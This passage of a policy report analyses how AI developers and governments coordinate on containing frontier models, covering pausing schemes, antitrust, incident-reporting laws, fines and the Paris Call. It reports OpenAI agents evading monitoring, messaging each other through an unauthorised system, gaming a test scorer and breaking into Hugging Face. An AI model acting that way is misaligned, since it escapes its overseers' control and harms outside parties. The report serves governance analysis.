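On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

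The two companies made similar promises separately, and neither can enforce the other's. But an embedded evaluator could provide the verification that agreements on controls need. METR's investigation at OpenAI began after the harm, and OpenAI set the dates it covered. An evaluator already there in late May might have heard about the agents' messages in time to act.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). How much the evaluators can see is disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks the companies are doing something useful but falling short of their promise, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide.

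"Employee-like" is also a vague standard. Most of OpenAI's employees did not know about the agents' messages in May, so an evaluator with an ordinary employee's view of the company could have missed them too. A stronger promise would give evaluators the right to see every serious alert and to warn people outside the company.

METR, an outside organization, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Governments may need such figures, but rivals can also use them to judge how close the race is, which can encourage the risk-taking that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe.

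### A standards body without a government

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, to test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of its funding, because it would need expert staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

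OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports that the talks began before Amodei's essay.

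Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted their planned standards body to have federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies then decided to go ahead alone and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

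The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The September reports do not mention any powers to enforce them. OpenAI confirmed the talks, but the other details come from unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her publication had not verified them.

Without government involvement, the authority would have little in common with FINRA, which brokers have to join and whose rules a federal agency reviews. An AI developer could refuse to join the authority, or resign after a bad audit. The plan is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care, where researchers found no discernible benefit from making outside certification compulsory. If every founder has to approve each standard, the most reluctant one may decide how strict the standards are, as in Manzini's model of negotiated rules.

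The authority could still do useful preparatory work. Its members might agree on what counts as an incident and how to test a sandbox, and a legislature could later make those standards compulsory. Their agreement would also settle some technical questions that officials would otherwise have to ask the companies one by one.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed a joint declaration on AI safety at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The official list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

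Developers made their firmest commitment on shutdowns, promising mechanisms to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which the July incident began, which rules for released products would miss. But the commitment does not require developers to use these mechanisms at any particular point. OpenAI could stop its agents in July, but did not realise in time that it needed to.

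The wording on warnings is weaker. The signatories say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of timely reports about serious incidents, including reports between companies. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers also agreed to support independent testing where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decline.

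*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two developers could comply while making opposite decisions about the same dangerous model. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

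### A plan for pausing together

Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a much more demanding agreement in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
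5. Developers resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

OpenAI's agents first left one another messages and reached the internet in late May 2026. If the scheme had existed then, and the developers had agreed to treat such behaviour as a failed test, OpenAI would have stopped similar runs and told its rivals, who would have stopped theirs and checked for the same behaviour. The agents would then have been much less likely to reach Hugging Face in July. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to recognise the behaviour as a failure, and the company's monitoring did not cover the tests that led to the break-in.

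The scheme's main attraction is that a developer doesn't fall behind its rivals by pausing, because they pause too. A company that stopped alone for six weeks would fall six weeks behind. A shared pause still leaves each company with idle staff and delayed income, but it removes the competitive disadvantage that made even a cheap control unattractive in the example where a careful firm lost business to a careless one.

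An agreement that all developers will pause if one fails a test gives them new reasons to cheat. A company whose failure might stop the whole industry has more reason to choose tests that its models will pass, and its rivals have less reason to object. A company that is far behind might instead want a model to fail, since a joint pause would hold back the leader and give the slower company time to catch up on work that the pause didn't cover.

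Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what would make developers stop.

| Version | Why a developer would pause |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure |
| Joint agreement | It has agreed with other developers to pause under certain conditions |
| Shared auditor | It has agreed to pause if any participant's model fails the auditor's tests |
| Legal requirement | The law requires it to run the tests and to pause if a model fails |

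The shared auditor would make the results easier to verify, because developers wouldn't have to show their models to one another, but a mistake by the auditor would affect all of them. Only the legal version could bind a developer that didn't want to take part. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but expected practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

None of the four arrangements that developers have made or planned includes the third step, in which a company stops because of a rival's result. Developers have carried out parts of the other steps on their own by testing their models and sometimes pausing when they found a problem.

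### Pausing alone

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It paused training again in September, after its agents were involved in further unauthorised activity. These pauses are evidence that a frontier developer can stop when it wants to, but they followed incidents at OpenAI itself. The company had the strongest private reasons to stop then, because it had just learned that its own controls didn't work, and regulators and customers were watching.

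Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. Under a weaker policy adopted in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, describes a later pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same.

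The February condition closely resembles the race model's result that the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. When the leading companies are close together, a developer with such a policy will rarely pause. A conditional pledge could still help if every developer made one and could see that the others had stopped, but this again requires an agreement and a way to check that developers are keeping it.

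In November, Anthropic delayed a model on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half the lead of a company three months ahead.

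Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. A company that trained three such models a year would do this capabilities research without its newest model for six weeks a year, though its researchers could still use older models. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on all frontier developers.

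Critics question how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when pretraining begins. During the waiting period, Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The company kept releasing products, including two new models on November 9.

One piece of evidence that the delay was real is that Anthropic had mentioned it in October in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provided some of the verification that the developers' agreements lack, although it can't show whether the extra weeks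 made the model safer.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI. This isn't good evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because a stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. This shows that Anthropic's delay did not halt the industry, but not that Google sped up in response, since companies prepare releases long in advance.

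Amodei hopes that responsible companies can lead the others to follow their example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also argues that a leading developer pushes its rivals to build more powerful models faster, as well as to make them safer.

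Events in autumn 2026 give Amodei some support. OpenAI promised to match the evaluator pledge within days. But that pledge is a small burden compared with a long delay in training, and the coverage of Anthropic's six-week delay mentions no rival that also delayed. Competition for staff and reputation may be enough to spread the less burdensome controls.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts are particularly strict about agreements to limit output. If frontier developers jointly decided to train fewer models or release them later, customers might have less choice and pay higher prices. A court could treat such an agreement as a cartel, even if its purpose was safety.

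Good intentions aren't a complete defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule against members competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. The US government has also been suspicious of joint decisions about the pace of technology. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled the case without admitting that they had done so.

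A legal analysis on Mondaq sorts possible agreements among AI developers by how close they come to ordinary business decisions. Sharing technical information about attacks, flaws and defences is relatively safe under antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But the statement concerned cybersecurity and did not cover agreements on when to release a model, how much to spend on training or how fast to advance. Companies are legally expected to compete on those decisions.

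In September 2026, current and former enforcers were mostly sceptical of exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would use it to keep competitors out. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance.

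Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's Lehane said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google, and Altman said it didn't have to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

These statements are convincing for shared warnings, joint tests and perhaps common standards, but they don't settle whether developers may pause together. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, which is doubtful when the risk spreads from one company to another. Hugging Face, for example, could not have made OpenAI's sandbox safer by improving its own products.

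Companies unsure whether a plan to coordinate would break antitrust law can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge the plan, or wait for general guidance. Either would indicate how federal agencies are likely to act, but states and private companies could still sue, and private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Only Congress can create a new exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September, a person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal. As Claims Journal describes it, the exemption would not cover a joint pause.

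Each developer may legally pause by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A statute requiring every developer to pause would also avoid most of the antitrust problems of a negotiated pause, because the companies wouldn't be agreeing among themselves to limit output.

### The charge of protecting incumbents

Some smaller companies suspect that the leading developers want rules that will hold back everyone else. On September 13, 2026, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

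Freedom Bunker reports a related argument about legislation from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil. He thinks that if the rules apply only to developers that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and keep others out. He also worries about giving officials the power to shut down AI systems without asking who will control the officials.

These critics have a reasonable case about the planned standards authority. The three companies designing it compete with firms that may later have to meet its standards, and they could require testing that they already do and that a smaller company can't afford. Even a rule made in good faith can put smaller companies at a disadvantage, because a fixed cost such as METR's $400,000 in computing credits for six days is a much larger burden on a startup than on OpenAI.

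One reply is that rules can be limited to the most capable models, and so would mainly affect the companies accused of wanting them. A startup that builds a video tool would then have no duties. This reply is less convincing for a company like Cohere, which might one day train a model near the threshold when the rules have already been written. Lehane replied that companies in other industries, such as airlines, have often helped each other on safety. That is true, but it is weak evidence that a particular AI standard is fair.

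Agreements often need some way to penalise outsiders, such as refusing to share warnings or test facilities with them. This could protect the public from a careless developer, but members could also use it to protect themselves from a cheaper competitor. That risk is hard to remove completely, but an authority could reduce it by giving small companies and the public a say, publishing the reasons for its decisions, and letting rejected companies appeal to someone outside the industry.

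Cohere signed the Paris Call in November alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits Gomez's claim that he doesn't oppose safety rules as such. Governments helped write the declaration, and Cohere did not have to accept a standard set by its largest competitors.

### Which causes of breakdown are visible

Competition is the best-documented obstacle. Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead, and warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Both admissions are damaging for a company that advertises its caution. Promises are also clearly going unverified, since outsiders can't tell exactly when Anthropic's delay took place, and the companies control how much their evaluators learn.

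Membership in the Paris Call is also incomplete. Google and Meta stayed out, although Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* confirms that both signed the voluntary White House accord in September. The Paris Call requires so little that a company would gain almost nothing by free-riding on it. The two companies may have disliked the text, preferred to deal with Washington, or had some other reason.

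There is less evidence for the obstacles that arise in bargaining, because developers negotiate in private. They may be exaggerating the cost of controls to one another or holding out for terms that suit them. A disagreement inside the Trump administration caused the only setback that sources describe in the talks on a standards authority. Antitrust law may have discouraged developers from discussing a joint pause, although developers that don't want one could also use the law as an excuse.

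Secret cheating on an agreement between developers is the most speculative cause. It matters a lot in theory, but the agreements so far contain few duties precise enough to break. For example, a developer could send the Forum no warnings for a year and still comply with a voluntary agreement.

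## What governments have required of AI developers

California can fine a developer that fails to report a serious incident within 15 days, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary. Legislators in Europe and several American states have begun to set such duties, but they mostly let each company decide how to keep its models under control. These laws are the closest thing AI has to a framework that sets requirements and delegates the details.

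### Duties set by law

| Law | Duty most relevant to containment | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; protect the model against theft | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
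| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

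The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers can follow the Code or show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, and the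 European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

California leaves more to the developer. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must describe how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. But the law sets no standard for how well the developer must do any of this. A California State Assembly analysis says developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* notes that the law requires neither a shutdown switch nor a fixed set of tests.

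Under SB 53, a company whose framework makes few commitments can comply by doing little. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law resembles the state planning laws for toxic chemicals, which let factories choose their own goals.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a company's promises easier to check. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework. It must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. A safety employee at OpenAI who understood the agents' messages in May might have qualified for this protection if the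 danger was grave enough.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with an agreement to bring it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The final version kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that know more than their regulator does.

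Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In October 2026, California's governor signed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A related idea appeared in California's SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits as an incentive to take part. But a certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, and the chemical industry's experience suggests that audits do little unless somebody acts on the results.

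### Applying the laws to the July break-in

If the behaviour that one OpenAI team saw in late May was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, the company had to report it by about mid-June, roughly a month before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
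2. a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt in July, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. That leaves the fourth kind of incident, which involves deception. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message system, and many were trying to fool the test's scorer. A lawyer could call this deception, but could also argue that it didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. The test, ExploitGym, was designed to bring out hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI or other organisations.

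The law might therefore not have required OpenAI to tell the state anything in May. The definition of an incident in California's SB 53 is close to the narrow one that the Frontier Model Forum prefers. SB 53 counts loss of control only once someone has been hurt, while Gomez and colleagues would treat it as serious before then.

The EU's rules also fit the break-in awkwardly. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems to suit such a case, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A regulator might have relied on the small part of the activity that came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

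### Warning the authorities but not the neighbours

Even a prompt report in May would probably not have reached Hugging Face. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the state can pass them on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That list doesn't include other companies, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how New York's urgent disclosures also go to an authority. Under the EU Act, reports go to the AI Office and national authorities.

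None of these reporting duties requires a developer to warn its rivals or the companies its agents are likely to reach next, or to pause because another developer has had an incident. The closest SB 53 comes to joint action is its requirement that each large developer describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Other laws can require a warning in particular cases. Data breach laws, for example, usually require a company to tell people when somebody has stolen their personal data, but that duty falls mainly on the company that held the data, which in the July incident was the victim.

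If reports go to an authority first, an official can combine those from several developers and notice a common cause. A company may also be more candid with an agency that keeps its secrets than with a competitor. But this arrangement works only if the agency can recognise an urgent warning and has the power and staff to alert others within hours. California allows 15 days for most reports, while OpenAI's agents took only three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems.

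After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed on a convention requiring a country that has a nuclear accident to notify "forthwith" the states that the accident may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar rule for AI would need a list of contacts at companies and cloud providers, and some protection for developers whose good-faith warnings turn out to be wrong.

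### Fines and a week's revenue

Whether these fines could deter a large developer depends on how they compare with what it gains by going without a control. For scale, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $4.59 billion for all of 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

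| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, a later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, based on revenue in 2025 | about $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU, based on revenue in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |

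New York's original bill had fines of $10 million and $30 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Even $30 million would have been less than four hours of revenue. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's size, but it is based on the previous year, so it lags far behind the current size of a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

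Revenue overstates the gain from skipping a control, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and a company that delays a model usually still sells it later. Revenue growth allows a rough estimate of the gain. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third. If it kept growing by that amount each quarter, and a control delayed all of that growth by six weeks, the company would take in about $2.5 billion less in a quarter. If only 1% of that were profit, skipping the control would gain the company $25 million, far more than either state's maximum fine for a single violation.

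The EU's fine might be large enough to deter violations in some cases. If the chance of detection is one in four, the maximum fine of $1.5 billion amounts to an expected penalty of about $380 million. That would exceed the gain from a single quarter if less than about 15% of the extra revenue were profit. But this assumes the regulator would impose the maximum, and the penalty would need to be larger if complying with a control meant giving up several quarters of growth.

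The state fines are too small to justify even some cheap controls on financial grounds. METR's six-day check at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits. If California detected one violation in four, the expected fine would be $250,000 per violation, so a company that cared only about money would risk the fine rather than pay for such a check. A court could fine a company for several violations, but the fines for 20 violations in California would still total less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue.

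Companies also care about lawsuits, customers and their reputation, so a small fine that comes with an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules can matter more than the money alone. The nuclear industry's record suggests that a shutdown is a stronger penalty, because the owner of the Peach Bottom plant lost far more from its shutdown than from the fine. The European Commission's power to take a model off the market could have a similar effect, whereas SB 53 relies on fines.

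### Promises made in Washington

The American federal government has chosen voluntary measures. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In June 2026 he signed a new order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

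On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
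- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord covers the July break-in better than SB 53 does, since it mentions unintended access and applies during training. More frontier developers have also joined it than joined the Paris Call. But it is voluntary and fits on one page. As Crowell & Moring note, it says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

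The auditor reports to the company's own board. This could help directors learn whether a control works, but it doesn't inform rivals or regulators, so it can't provide the verification that an agreement between competitors needs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could produce the common definitions of incidents and tests that developers still lack, but they could also lead to more antitrust suits like those plaintiffs have already filed over alleged coordination to slow AI.

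On October 4, five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### What governments promised in Paris

The Paris Call of November 2026 contains promises by governments as well as developers' commitments on shutdown mechanisms and early warning. Governments recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both could matter when an incident spreads, because victims may be in a different country from the developer and may depend on an insider to learn what happened.

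The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Companies already have this duty in countries with demanding standards, and where there are no standards the commitment adds nothing until the authorities set or recognise some. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

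The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies as supporters on November 9. By the next day, Government.nl listed nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Canada's version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

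These differences are small, but the missing countries are a serious problem. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign. Stanciuc reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks anyway. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU sets common rules for its members. The governments that signed can do little about a developer in California or Hangzhou except through their own markets.

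### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November 30 essay, calling it an incident reporting hotline.

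A hotline lets a government pass on a warning quickly, but only once it has received the warning. If OpenAI had an incident that threatened Chinese companies, no general federal law would require it to tell the US government. California's law might require it to tell the state within 15 days, and state officials could then decide to inform the federal government, which could call the Chinese government. Agents that break into a company in three days would have finished long before that call. A federal reporting duty with a deadline of a day or two would make the hotline far more useful.

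The other difficulty is getting the other government to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments are most likely to refuse contact when they suspect each other, and an AI attack from the other country would create that suspicion. In July, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether its intruder was a criminal, a hostile state or a test that had gone wrong. A warning from the developer's government could prevent a dangerous mistake if the receiving government believed it.

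Regular meetings could build some of that trust before an emergency. The two governments could agree on what counts as an incident, exchange technical contacts and practise with invented cases. They wouldn't have to agree on how fast to develop AI or share anything about their best models. This kind of cooperation looks like it fits the baggage model, because each side benefits from doing its own part. A binding limit on training would be much harder, because each side would have to trust the other not to break it and pull ahead.

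### Proposals for binding federal rules

Several bills in Congress would replace AI developers' voluntary commitments with legal requirements. The FRONTIER Act has provisions on internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Tam describes other bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reporting, testing before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None of these bills had become law by late November 2026.

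Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill in September 2025 that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before releasing them. Developers that violate it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That is about half of one percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, so the bill would constrain developers mostly through its ban on releasing unevaluated models.

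Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on November 30. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in detail:

1. Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
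2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. Officials could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, as banks do with their supervisors.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.
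5. Officials could stop the training or release of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

He would make these rules compulsory because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. Firm C creates the same problem in the three-firm example, and voluntary agreement doesn't solve it. He would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier.

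The first three principles are the most directly relevant to containment. OpenAI's agents first escaped during training and internal tests, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late, as would most of what governments have asked for until now. The power to block internal use would let an official stop a test that the developer wanted to continue.

The waiting period addresses a different danger, that AI systems might improve their successors faster than people can check them. A company that produced three such models a year would be unable to use its newest one in this research for 180 to 270 days, or about half to three-quarters of the year. Its rivals would have the same handicap, which is the main advantage of a law over Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

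The fifth principle leaves open the hardest question, which is where to set the levels of capability and safety. Amodei gives no values and would let a qualified agency choose them. An agency can respond to new evidence faster than a legislature, but it will need the companies' help to decide what is dangerous, and they will lobby over every number. The threshold experiments suggest that a published threshold can help even if it is set at the wrong level, as long as everybody knows what it is.

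Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the rules. This would give developers a reason to do more than the legal minimum. It would also let a victim like Hugging Face sue for its losses without proving that OpenAI had broken a safety regulation.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei as believing that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz doubts this and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that makes every developer behave like Anthropic would still leave a great deal of danger.

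### Rules through access to a market

Countries without frontier developers can still set conditions for companies that sell there. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored access about a month later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

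These changes burdened developers less than a pause in training would. If a country imposes a heavier burden, a developer may prefer to leave. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new multimodal model from the EU because it found regulation there unpredictable. Users and businesses in a small market may lose more from a withdrawal than the developer does.

A group of countries would have a better chance. Few developers could give up the combined market of Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, all of which have signed the Paris Call. These countries could, for instance, admit only models whose developers accept inspection of their internal testing and promise to warn foreign companies that an incident may reach. They would first have to solve their own coordination problem, because each would be tempted to make an exception for a popular model. The Montreal Protocol's trade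 limits worked partly because customs officers could recognise the banned goods. But an official can't tell from using a model whether its developer isolated it properly during training, so market access would have to depend on inspections at the developer.

Britain could host negotiations on this when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. According to Libnanews, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a priority during that term.

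### The case against binding rules

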